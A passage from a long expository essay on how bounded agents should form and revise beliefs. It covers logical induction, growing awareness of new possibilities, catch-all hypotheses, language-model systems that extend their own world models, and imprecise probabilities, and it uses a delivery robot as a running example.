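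Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object instead that the market pays out according to one chosen formal theory, and this leaves unexplained why an agent should trust that theory. They would prefer an account in which formal theories earn trust by making money on the market.

### Choices that keep their promises

A logical inductor has beliefs but no rule for acting on them. The obvious rule is to maximize expected utility, using its market prices as probabilities. Suppose a robot follows this rule, and the prices wrongly give crossing a bridge a terrible expected result. The robot never crosses, so bets about what would happen if it crossed never come due, and no trader can profit by correcting the price. Occasional random actions would help, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) don't want rationality to require them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* tests choices directly instead.

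The agent faces a series of decisions. In each one it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. It also has a class of hypotheses, each a program that recommends an option and predicts its reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if it keeps rejecting a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than its own estimate, it must have tested that hypothesis again and again by doing what the hypothesis recommends. The total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions must grow without limit.

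Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, 0 or 1, and the other pays a sure amount that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. Under Bayesian theory the agent should compute each digit, which it can't do. One hypothesis is to always take the sure amount, with a predicted payoff equal to that amount. The prediction is always right, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis. Another is to bet on the digit, with a predicted payoff of 0.49. The digits average 0.5, so the bet pays more than predicted, and the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The agent's estimates of what it will earn must therefore rise to about 0.5 when the sure amount is 0.4, and to 0.6 when the sure amount is 0.6. Since it may not overestimate, it must earn 0.55 on average, which requires betting on the digit when the sure amount is 0.4 and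 taking the sure amount when it is 0.6, with at most rare exceptions.

The same conditions handle decisions that refer to the agent itself. In one such decision, the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent runs into a contradiction, because whichever option it knows it will choose, the other is worth more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. It may have regret, since the second option would have paid 1, but no agent could collect that payoff without making random choices.

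Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Small allowances let hypotheses with little money bid again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and the researchers prove that this is unavoidable in general.

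The theory predicts little about what happens when two such agents play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. The two agents can learn to cooperate and get 3 each, but they can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than 1 on average.

The theory has a more serious gap for the delivery robot. It assumes that the agent considers only the reward from its present decision and always has another decision to make. It also requires the agent to test hypotheses by taking the actions they recommend. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for crossing a weak bridge, the robot must try crossing it, and the first attempt may destroy the robot.

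### Putting the agent into its own model

Savage's framework also has trouble with self-reference. It separates states from acts, so the robot can't assign a probability to "I will cross". The robot must also rank every conceivable act, even an act that would destroy the robot only if the bridge is sound.

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework puts everything the agent can consider, including its own acts and beliefs, into one collection of propositions. Each has a probability and a desirability, which is the average value of the ways it could be true:

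Des(A) = Σ P(B | A) Des(A and B)

The sum runs over a set of possibilities B, exactly one of which is true. The agent doesn't have to rank acts it considers impossible.

Suppose the robot knows that its control software rarely crosses weak bridges, so that only 2% of the bridges it crosses are weak. The desirability of "I will cross" is then 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. With the original 10% probability that the bridge is weak, it would be −1. If the software has already used data that the robot's explicit beliefs leave out, the robot's choice is evidence about the bridge. If not, relying on the higher figure is wishful thinking, since crossing doesn't strengthen a bridge. Writers who prefer the framework for an agent that models itself value its ability to express the question of whether the agent's choice is evidence. The framework doesn't answer that question, and people can combine it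 with different rules for choosing.

The framework also has drawbacks. Unlike in Savage's theorem, an agent's preferences generally don't determine a single probability distribution. If the robot becomes certain that it will take the detour, "I will cross" has probability zero and its desirability is undefined, so the difficulty about untaken actions returns. Because logically equivalent statements count as the same proposition, the agent must still be logically omniscient.

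### Revision or replacement?

*Reflective Bayesianism* treats subjective probability as the core of Bayesianism and argues that a Bayesian can have good reason to change its beliefs without conditioning. Suppose a task depends on the prime factors of a large number. An agent that doesn't know them can still trust another probability distribution more than its own if that distribution's description includes running a reliable factoring program. Running the program then changes the agent's beliefs, although it has observed nothing new about the outside world. Thinking can therefore give an agent information unless it has unlimited computing power.

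Logical induction fits this description fairly well. It keeps probabilities, bets and approximate conditional probabilities, and it is coherent in the limit. But it is not Bayesian in the full sense, because its prices on a given day need not form a probability distribution and it doesn't update them by conditioning a fixed prior on new evidence. On any day it has explicit prices for only finitely many sentences and sets all the others to zero. It can raise those zeros later, which conditioning never allows.

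Bounded inductive rationality departs further from Bayesianism, since the agent needs neither a probability distribution nor a value for each option it rejects. The agent still learns to value a lottery at its average payout, so it agrees with expected utility theory where it can apply that theory. The case for revising Bayesianism is therefore stronger for beliefs than for choices. A robot can reasonably start with a rough probability that a bridge is weak and revise it when the stress calculation finishes. Neither theory yet specifies how good that first guess has to be before the robot crosses.

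## How should beliefs change when an agent meets a possibility it had never considered?

An agent that has never considered the true explanation is worse off than a robot waiting for a stress calculation, which at least knows what it is unsure about. Suppose the delivery robot finds its usual street closed. It considers two explanations, roadworks with probability 0.6 and a fallen tree with probability 0.4. Then it thinks of a third, a street market. What probabilities should it now give the three explanations?

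Conditioning can't tell an agent how to change its beliefs when it meets a possibility it had never considered. The robot's probabilities for roadworks and a fallen tree add up to 1, so the market has a probability of zero, which conditioning can't raise. If the robot then sees a fruit stall, which neither roadworks nor a tree could account for, that observation also had a probability of zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

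### Keeping the old ratios

Philosophers and economists distinguish two ways awareness can grow. In a refinement, the agent splits a possibility it had already considered, as when the robot realizes roadworks may last a day or a week. In an expansion, it adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones, such as the market.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, put it in a general form. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already had in mind, then

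P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and P⁺ its probability afterwards. If the robot gives the market 0.2, it has 0.8 left to share between roadworks and a fallen tree. It keeps their ratio at 3 to 2, so they get 0.48 and 0.32. In the refinement, roadworks stays at 0.6 and the robot divides that 0.6 between short and long jobs. The rule works like conditioning in reverse: if the robot later learns that there is no market, conditioning takes it back to 0.6 and 0.4.

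The idea is attractive because the robot seems to learn nothing about whether roadworks are more common than fallen trees by thinking of a market. But the rule does not determine the 0.2, and what the robot does can depend on that number. At the footbridge, after a silent reading from the crack detector, crossing had an expected utility of about 7.3 and the detour 4. Suppose the robot now realizes that a flood may have removed the bridge's deck, in which case crossing would have a utility of −100. If it keeps the old ratio between the probabilities of "sound" and "weak", it should cross only if it assigns the missing deck a probability below about 3%.

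One source for such a number is the agent's record of past surprises. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a formula that statisticians developed for estimating whether the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. After T observations of k different kinds, the probability that the next one is of a new kind is

(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

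Here θ reflects how strongly the agent expects novelty at the start, and α reflects how much each past novelty raises that expectation. Suppose the robot has met nine closed streets, five with roadworks and four with fallen trees. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance that the next closure has a new cause is (0.5 × 2 + 1) / (9 + 1), or 0.2. The chance is 0.1 with α = 0 and θ = 1, a version that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Schipper shows that the formula obeys reverse Bayesianism and works out which preferences correspond to it. The robot still has to choose α and θ. The formula suits repeated, similar events, such as street closures, and gives the chance of some new cause without giving the chance that the cause is a market.

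### The other tenant and the other tails

The philosopher Anna Mahtani challenged the rule's fixed ratios, which had looked safe. In the first example in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, your friend Bob shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower there. You consider only Bob and the landlord, and give each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. You know that Bob is a tenant, so you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that another tenant may live there.

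"Bob" and "a tenant" were equally probable before, so reverse Bayesianism keeps them equal. But the other tenant is also a tenant, so the two can be equal only if the other tenant gets probability zero. Restricting the rule to incompatible statements doesn't avoid this. "The landlord" and "a tenant" still cover every case, so each stays at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equal, so Bob gets 0.5 and the other tenant again gets zero. The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally probable and let "a tenant" become more probable.

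In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realize some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2 in both examples.

| Singer | Coin | Before (both) | Singer, after | Coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
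| Landlord | Heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bob | Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Other tenant | Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | Tails | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The old probabilities and the logical relations between the statements are the same in both examples, but the sensible answers differ. A new design on the back of a coin doesn't make tails more likely, while a second tenant makes it more likely that a tenant is singing.

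Steele and Stefánsson think that a ratio should stay fixed only if the new possibility is irrelevant as evidence to the comparison. Mahtani tests a precise version of this condition, on which the new possibility is irrelevant if it is incompatible with both statements being compared. This gives the right result for the singer, but for the coin it keeps heads and the lion equally probable, which wrongly lowers the probability of heads to 0.4. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction seems able to handle both cases.

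Mahtani asks how you would react on learning that a flat has another tenant, a possibility you had not considered. On a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, you would be mildly surprised. In the small flat of two close friends whom you had often visited, you would be astonished. Because your surprise differs, you must already have had some attitude towards the possibility, perhaps even a probability, without being conscious of it. Ordinary conditioning can then account for some changes in belief. For example, an unfamiliar voice in the shower makes you think of another tenant and is also evidence for one. When a possibility occurs to you without any new evidence, Mahtani offers only the start of an answer.

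This account fits some machines better than others. A robot whose beliefs are a table of numbers has no belief about anything outside the table. A language model may never mention a second tenant but still give reasonable odds when someone asks about one.

### Attempts to repair the rule

Steele and Stefánsson had already rejected reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement, using examples in which a new idea is itself relevant evidence. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's film at a foreign-language cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and you give each 50%. Then you realize that the film's language may be easy or difficult, and you put 80% on easy because you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded. If you also expect 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones to be thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises to 62%, whereas reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 50%. The new idea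 only divides the existing possibilities more finely, which is the kind of case where the rule had seemed safest.

Someone who defends keeping the ratios between old probabilities fixed could split the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility with those ratios intact, then revises them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, because the agent has learned nothing since the first. They also doubt that the old possibilities survive unchanged. "A thriller" was a single possibility before the agent considered difficulty, and now it covers both easy and difficult thrillers, so there is no clear line between the beliefs that a new idea affects and those it doesn't. In their view, an agent need not hold any of its old probabilities fixed.

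Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but divides them differently. The agent first works out how its new set of propositions corresponds to its old one, then extends its probabilities. Reverse Bayesianism applies at the second stage. Roussos suggests that the agent preserve whatever earlier reasoning the new idea has not disturbed. In the flat, you were presumably reasoning about individual people, and "a tenant" was just another description of Bob, so you would keep landlord and Bob equally probable. With the coin, you were reasoning about its two sides, and "lion" was another description of tails, so you would keep heads and tails equally probable.

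The proposal seems right about what separates the two examples. It also means that an agent needs to remember how it arrived at its probabilities. A robot that stores only the numbers can't carry out the first stage, because 0.5 is the same number whether it came from counting people or from the symmetry of a coin.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, doubts that there is much of a rule for such cases. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and "ordoliberals". Pettigrew thinks you may reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, as you would have done had you known of them all from the start. This doubles the ratio of liberal to conservative. A weakness of this reasoning is that it makes a group more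 probable whenever someone invents names for its factions, though Pettigrew claims only that it is permissible.

Pettigrew also takes six arguments for conditioning on new evidence and asks what each would require when awareness grows, and the results differ. On two of the arguments, the agent should choose the updating plan with the best expected result. These give no guidance here, because an agent can't calculate how a plan will perform for possibilities it hasn't thought of. Another two require the agent's present probabilities to be an average of the ones it might move to. That permits almost any response to a new idea, as long as the agent would have responded in the opposite way to some other idea. On the remaining two, the agent should keep its old probabilities in a refinement but can respond to an expansion in any way.

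The last two arguments judge new beliefs from the standpoint of the old ones, so they work only while the old ones keep their authority. Pettigrew argues that a new possibility can take that authority away, because it reveals that the agent set its prior without considering every possibility. If you give a probability of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, you will pay £1 for each of three tickets, one per view, that pay £3 if Jan holds that view. Once you realize that Jan may be a leftist, you can see that the three bets together lose £3 if she is and break even otherwise. This gives you a reason to change your probabilities, but it doesn't tell you by how much. The new possibility usually undermines only related beliefs and leaves others, such as your beliefs about breakfast, unaffected.

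If Pettigrew is right, Bayesian theory constrains agents in a large world much less than it seems to. Two robots with the same prior and the same evidence must agree as long as both only condition on that evidence. Each time they consider a new possibility, their beliefs may diverge without either robot making a mistake that its designers could identify. An agent that committed to a plan before considering the new possibility has a further problem, which *Open-minded updatelessness* addresses by having the agent reassess the plan under a revised prior.

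### "None of the above"

Perhaps the robot should never have given roadworks and trees a total probability of 1. It could have kept 0.2 for a catch-all, "something else". The market's probability would then come from the catch-all, and discovering the market would be a refinement instead of an expansion.

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends this approach as part of orthodox Bayesianism. On the orthodox view, the full set of possibilities is everything that could be true, and that set doesn't grow when an agent thinks of a new one. If the robot knows that its two explanations leave some cases out, the rules of probability already require it to assign a probability to the rest. If it later splits its 0.2 into 0.15 for a market and 0.05 for anything else, de Canson calls this an increase in discernment, since the robot can now tell apart cases it used to lump together.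 The same description fits someone who learns to distinguish prose poems from poems in verse.

Critics object that nobody can say how probable a catch-all is, because nobody knows what evidence to expect if it is true. De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a possibility that we can't describe. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even if you can't name another genre. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has a reason to expect that the right one has not been proposed yet. It is also hard to assign probabilities to many hypotheses that are clearly described. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may use a catch-all, but are not convinced that rationality requires one. They add that a proposition with no specified content may be too abstract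 to be useful.

De Canson's examples show that a catch-all can have a sensible probability, but a decision needs two more numbers that are harder to find. Suppose the robot at the footbridge gives 81% to "sound", 9% to "weak" and 10% to the catch-all, "some other danger". The detector then stays silent. To update, the robot must estimate how likely silence is if there is some other danger. If silence is certain in that case, the probability of the catch-all rises to about 12%. If the chance of silence is only one in ten, it falls to about 1.3%.

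The robot also needs a utility for crossing in a state that it can't describe. If the detour is still worth 4 in that state and silence is certain, the robot should cross only if crossing there is worth more than about −21. If the chance of silence is one in ten, it should cross even if the unknown danger would destroy it, a utility of −100. The description "some other danger" doesn't help the robot choose between these assumptions. Records of similar bridges might help, if it has them.

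### Expecting surprises

An agent can expect surprises without being able to say what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson find this puzzling, because nobody can predict which possibility they will come to consider, yet people learn which situations tend to produce surprises. Their example is solar radiation management, a proposed technique for limiting climate change. Even its supporters admit that science can't yet predict the effects of using it worldwide.

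*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) builds this kind of expectation into a model of an agent that learns about causes. The agent assigns probabilities to causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. It chooses actions both for their immediate results and for what it can learn from them. It also has fallback beliefs for observations that its current models rule out, though it doesn't expect to need them.

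One example retells a story about British colonial India. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, hoping people will hunt the snakes. The governor's causal model predicts a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras for the money, some escape, and the actual utility is −5. The governor's model left out breeding, so only the fallback beliefs can account for the result.

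Halpern and colleagues then consider an agent that knows its models may be incomplete. It needs two extra ingredients. For each action a, ξ(a) is the probability that the action will reveal something it can't foresee, and v* is the value it places on such a discovery. With V(a) as the expected value of the action if no surprise occurs, the value of the action becomes

V*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a)

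Suppose the governor sets v* at −5, expects no surprises without a bounty, and ignores later periods. The bounty then has a value of −1 − 4ξ, so the governor should abandon the plan if ξ, the chance of a surprise, is above one in four. The governor can reach this decision without thinking of snake breeding.

The value v* can also be high, such as when the agent expects discoveries to help it later. It will then seek out surprises, especially when its familiar options are poor. So the sign and size of v* determine whether the agent is curious or cautious, and the agent has to guess both. This guess works much like the values that Hammond's agent assigns where it cuts off its decision tree. A single v* also has to cover every surprise, whether it is a shortcut or a hole in the road. The formula still improves on a bare catch-all, because the chance of a surprise can differ between actions.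 The robot could assign a high chance of surprise to unfamiliar bridges and a low one to the detour without describing what might go wrong.

### Programs that extend their own models

The theories so far cover what an agent should believe once it has thought of a new possibility, but not how to find one. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built a system that finds new possibilities and works out what to believe about them. They tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions. The player sees only the screen and the rewards, and has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels can add new objects and rules.

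Their system keeps three descriptions of a game:

- notes in ordinary language, which can hold half-formed guesses and open questions
- a Python program that predicts the result of each action
- a table that counts what happened each time an action affected a given type of object in a given context

A language model writes the notes and the program. Whenever the program makes a wrong prediction, the system stops its current plan, collects related examples and has the language model repair the program to fit everything observed so far.

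The table is the Bayesian part. Suppose clicking on a blue square has changed its colour in six of ten attempts. Laplace's rule then gives a 7/12 probability of a change, with an uncertainty score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system is built on the assumption that the game involves no chance, so mixed results suggest that it is treating different situations as the same, and it searches for a distinction that would separate them. If all six changes happened next to a wall and all four failures happened elsewhere, splitting the cases lowers the score to 0.54 for squares next to a wall and 0.65 for the others. The system has refined its possibilities in response to conflicting data, and it uses the remaining uncertainty to decide what to try next.

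With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model, the system finished 20 of the 25 public games. It scored 78.4% on a measure that compares its use of actions with that of human players, while Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5%. Without the Bayesian table, the system scored 58.2% and finished 12 games. In several of the games it then failed, it repeated familiar actions and never tested the one it needed. Random exploration did not make up for the missing table and often hindered play.

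These results support a limited role for Bayesian methods in a large world. The table showed where the system's model was probably wrong, which added about 20 points. The language model supplied the new hypotheses, and the system replaced its program outright instead of conditioning on the evidence. The notes kept the observations behind each guess, which is the kind of record that Roussos's first stage seems to need. But the games are deterministic, and a mistake wastes only a few moves. A program that fits everything observed can still be wrong about an object the player has never touched.

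*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to household robots. A robot asked to serve a heated chicken burger may not know where the burger is, whether it contains chicken, or what the microwave's buttons do. A language model compares the request with what the robot knows and proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps, such as "there may be a plate in the second fridge". Each hypothesis comes with a condition for checking it. For example, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open to check for the plate, and must be holding the plate to check its colour.

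The planner treats these checks as actions and mixes them with the steps of the task. A model that interprets images evaluates the result of each check. If a hypothesis turns out to be false, the language model proposes others, using a record of past failures to avoid repeats. In tests in simulation and with real robots, the method let robots fill gaps in their knowledge and carry out tasks.

Xiao and colleagues present their method as Bayesian planning, but the practical version marks each hypothesis as true, false or unknown instead of giving it a probability. It also treats any hypothesis without a checking condition as true. This may be harmless for a hypothesis about the colour of a plate but dangerous for one about what a button does.

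### Can AI invent a new hypothesis?

When a language model suggests a fridge, a market or a flooded bridge, the robot becomes aware of a possibility that is new to it but was already in the model's training data. This resembles Mahtani's account, in which people had an attitude to the possibility all along. An agent in a large world may also need hypotheses that nobody has written down.

AI produced something of this kind in October 2026, with the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had always known that the hypothesis might be false, but nobody had thought of the algorithm that the refutations depended on. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model found the core of that algorithm without human help. It is no longer plausible that AI can only choose among ideas that people have already had.

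Success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where it takes longer to find out that an idea is wrong. A mathematician or a proof checker can reject a bad step without running an experiment, and a correct proof settles the matter. A model asked to invent a better method for training AI systems would need costly experiments with noisy results, and it could mistake the noise for a success.

Both tasks also leave out part of the delivery robot's problem. Each begins with a stated question, but the robot has to notice for itself that its list of possibilities is incomplete. The system that played the ARC-AGI-3 games noticed gaps mainly through failed predictions and conflicting results. The robot can learn about closed streets this way, but at the footbridge it may not survive its first failed prediction.

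## Should an agent hold a set of probabilities instead of one?

An agent that has thought of every possibility may still have no grounds for an exact probability. Ellsberg's urn, for example, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone wary of unknown odds prefers a bet on "red" to one on "blue", and a bet on "not red" to one on "not blue". No probabilities r, b and y for the three colours fit both preferences, because the first requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. Every bet pays either a dollar or nothing, so the choices don't depend on how much the person values a dollar, and an ordinary dislike of risk can't explain them.

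Not everyone chooses this way. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets. One asset paid out with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. A model that allows for dislike of unknown odds was the better fit for 43% of the people, and a model with a single probability distribution was the better fit for 45%. People may also avoid the unknown colours because they suspect the bet is rigged, and a Bayesian could share that suspicion. So the experiments show that the pattern is common, but not whether it is rational.

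### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents an agent's beliefs in place of a single distribution. For the urn, it contains every distribution with r = 1/3, b from 0 to 2/3, and y = 2/3 − b. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The lower expectation of a bet is its smallest expected value under any member.

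| Bet paying $1 | Probability of winning | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 33¢ | 33¢ |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0¢ | 67¢ |
| Not red | 2/3 | 67¢ | 67¢ |
| Not blue | 1/3 to 1 | 33¢ | $1 |

Anyone who ranks these bets by their lower expectations will make the choices that no single distribution allows.

The set holds more information than the ranges in the table. A bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of zero, but together they are worth 67 cents in every member, because b and y always add up to 2/3. When evidence arrives, the agent conditions each member on it, and the results form the new set.

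### What a single number leaves out

Suppose you have seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 flips, and you know nothing about a second coin. A Bayesian might give heads a probability of 1/2 for both. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence (how much there is) from which side it favours. The evidence favours neither side of either coin, but there is much more of it for the first. The philosopher James Joyce argues that beliefs should reflect this difference. An agent with credal sets can do this by assigning heads a probability of exactly 1/2 for the first coin and a range for the second.

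A Bayesian can reply that a single distribution already captures the difference between the coins, because it responds differently to new data about each. By Laplace's rule, one more head would raise the forecast for the first coin from 0.5 to about 0.505, but the first head from the second coin would raise its forecast from 0.5 to about 0.67. The reply is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the first coin now. The width of a range is also an imperfect measure of how much evidence an agent has. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the agent has more evidence than before, but its range may still be wide.

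A stronger reason for using sets is that a neutral prior often depends on how one describes the problem. Suppose the delivery robot knows only that a 12-kilometre trip takes between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the probability of arriving within 90 minutes is 1/2. But the robot could also describe the trip by its average speed, which is between 6 and 12 kilometres an hour. If every speed is equally likely, the probability is 2/3. A credal set can include both distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a similar example from climate science, where the time ice spends in a cloud and the rate at which it falls describe nearly the same thing.

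Sometimes there isn't even an obvious list of neutral answers. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Adam Elga imagines a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga defends exact probabilities, partly because agents without them may turn down pairs of bets that together guarantee a profit, but his example has become a favourite of those who reject exact probabilities.

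Exact probabilities for two events can also leave only a range for the probability of both. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the bridge being sound and 0.8 to the depot being open, but doesn't know whether the same storms affect both. The probability that the bridge is sound and the depot is open is then at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 and at most 0.8. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.72, but that assumes the two events are independent.

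### Must an agent have a best guess?

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that a rational agent doesn't have to judge, for every two outcomes, that one is more likely or that both are equally likely. The main example is whether pausing AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also hold back careful developers while reckless ones carry on. Even after much thought, a person may be unable to say which effect is more likely to outweigh the other, without thinking that the two are equally likely to do so.

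DiGiovanni supports the distinction with a test. Suppose the number of people who have signed a letter in favour of a pause rises from 34,000 to 40,000. Someone who had thought the pause exactly as likely to help as not should now favour it, because the new signatures are slight evidence that it would help. But someone who had suspended judgment can reasonably continue to do so. In their credal set, every probability that the pause would help rises a little, but some are still above one half and others below.

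An opponent could answer that the person has an exact probability but can't detect it by introspection. That may be true of people, but it doesn't help much with a robot that stores its probabilities as numbers, because we can read the number and still ask what justifies it.

One objection to holding a set of probabilities is that you would name a single number if forced to, and perhaps that number is your real belief. DiGiovanni replies that a forced answer is at most one more piece of evidence, and that in unfamiliar fields intuition may point the wrong way. A harder objection is that the best forecasters give exact probabilities for geopolitical events and do much better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that this is a reason not to use very wide ranges for such events, but doubts that the forecasters' record tells us much about questions as unfamiliar as the distant effects of advanced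 AI. The record also doesn't support unlimited precision. Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that most people would already find arbitrarily precise beliefs unreasonable, so the dispute is over how much imprecision a situation calls for.

Despite this argument, exact forecasts have one practical advantage. Designers can score them with a rule such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. According to Mahtani's survey, *Imprecise Probabilities*, some statisticians argue that no rule of this kind works for sets, which would make it harder to train a system to report an honest range than an honest number.

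### Where does the range end?

If choosing a probability of 0.55 is arbitrary, choosing a range from 0.4 to 0.7 seems to require two arbitrary choices. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are arbitrary. On this view, our beliefs are too vague for any formal model to fit them perfectly, but a range misrepresents them less than a single number does.

The concession matters more when the ends of a range come from a rough judgment. In Ellsberg's urn, the number of balls determines them, but the robot might have only a rough judgment of the probability that the bridge is weak. With the utilities used earlier, crossing is better than the detour only if that probability is below about 5.5%. If the range runs from 2% to 5%, crossing is better for every probability in it, but if it runs from 2% to 6%, the detour is better for some of them. A small change at one end can therefore matter as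 much as a small change in an exact probability.

### A distribution over distributions

Bayesians can also represent doubt about probabilities, by assigning probabilities to them. For the urn, an agent could treat every number of blue balls from 0 to 60 as equally likely. Averaging over these possibilities gives blue a probability of 1/3, the same as red. The agent then has no reason to prefer either bet, but it still learns differently about the two colours. If someone draws a blue ball and puts it back, the probability of blue on the next draw rises to about 0.45, whereas drawing and replacing a red ball leaves the probability of red at 1/3.

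However, the agent has to choose the second layer of probabilities too. It could instead assume that a fair coin flip decided whether each of the 60 balls was blue or yellow. This also gives blue a probability of 1/3 on the first draw, but seeing one blue ball raises it only to about 0.34. Both assumptions look neutral, but they lead the agent to learn different amounts from the same draw.

DiGiovanni argues that the considerations that left the first layer unsettled will often leave the weights in the second layer unsettled too. Giving everything equal weight doesn't solve this, because the answer depends on which range is weighted equally. Suppose an accident requires two failures, and the probability of the first and the probability of the second given the first could each be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The probability of an accident is then between 0.04 and 0.64. The midpoint of that range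 is 0.34, but multiplying the midpoints of the two original ranges gives 0.25.

The two-layer method is still a good choice when the second layer is based on a known process, such as a factory with records of how often its detectors are faulty. Without such a process, the method still gives an exact answer, but the exactness comes from the agent's assumptions.

### Evidence that makes beliefs vaguer

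Credal sets also have odd effects. In a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, you have no evidence about some claim X. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. If X is true, they write "X" on the heads side and "not X" on the tails side. If X is false, they do the reverse. They flip the coin, and it lands with "X" showing. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

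Suppose the members of your credal set give X probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. For a member that gives it probability x, the chance of heads with "X" showing was x/2, and the chance of tails with "X" showing was (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

P(heads | "X" is showing) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

Your probability for heads was exactly 1/2 before the coin landed, and now it ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. If the coin had shown "not X", each member of the set would have moved to 1 − x, which gives the same range. This widening is called dilation. White objects that you knew in advance that your belief would spread out whatever you saw, so starting with 1/2 seems irrational.

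Mahtani sets out a defence on which the inscription is relevant to how the coin landed. If X were "you have just won the lottery", for example, seeing "X" would be strong evidence for tails. Because you know nothing about X, you don't know whether the inscription favours heads or tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two possible results leave you with different sets of probabilities, even though the ranges for heads look the same. The vagueness was also there from the start, since the probability of "heads, with 'X' showing" already ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1/2.

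Restricting the starting set limits dilation. If its members give X probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of heads spreads only to that range. But dilation can still cause problems in practice. Suppose a detector has a lamp that turns red or green, but nobody recorded which colour means danger. A Bayesian robot that gives each wiring a probability of 1/2 will ignore the lamp. A robot with a wide credal set about the wiring will have a vaguer belief about the bridge after seeing either colour. For a Bayesian agent, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but dilation undermines this guarantee.

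### Certain of finding the truth

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) criticizes Bayesian agents for being too sure of themselves. Suppose an agent sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and must judge whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. No finite record settles the question. Belot considers an open-minded agent, one that further digits could always push towards either answer. A trickster can show it a repeating pattern until it thinks "rational" at least as likely as not, then break the pattern until it changes its mind, and go on like this forever.

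Belot proves that, in a standard topological sense of "most", most sequences keep such an agent switching forever. Yet the agent must give these sequences a total probability of zero because, by a theorem, every Bayesian agent is certain that its beliefs about such a question will converge to the truth.

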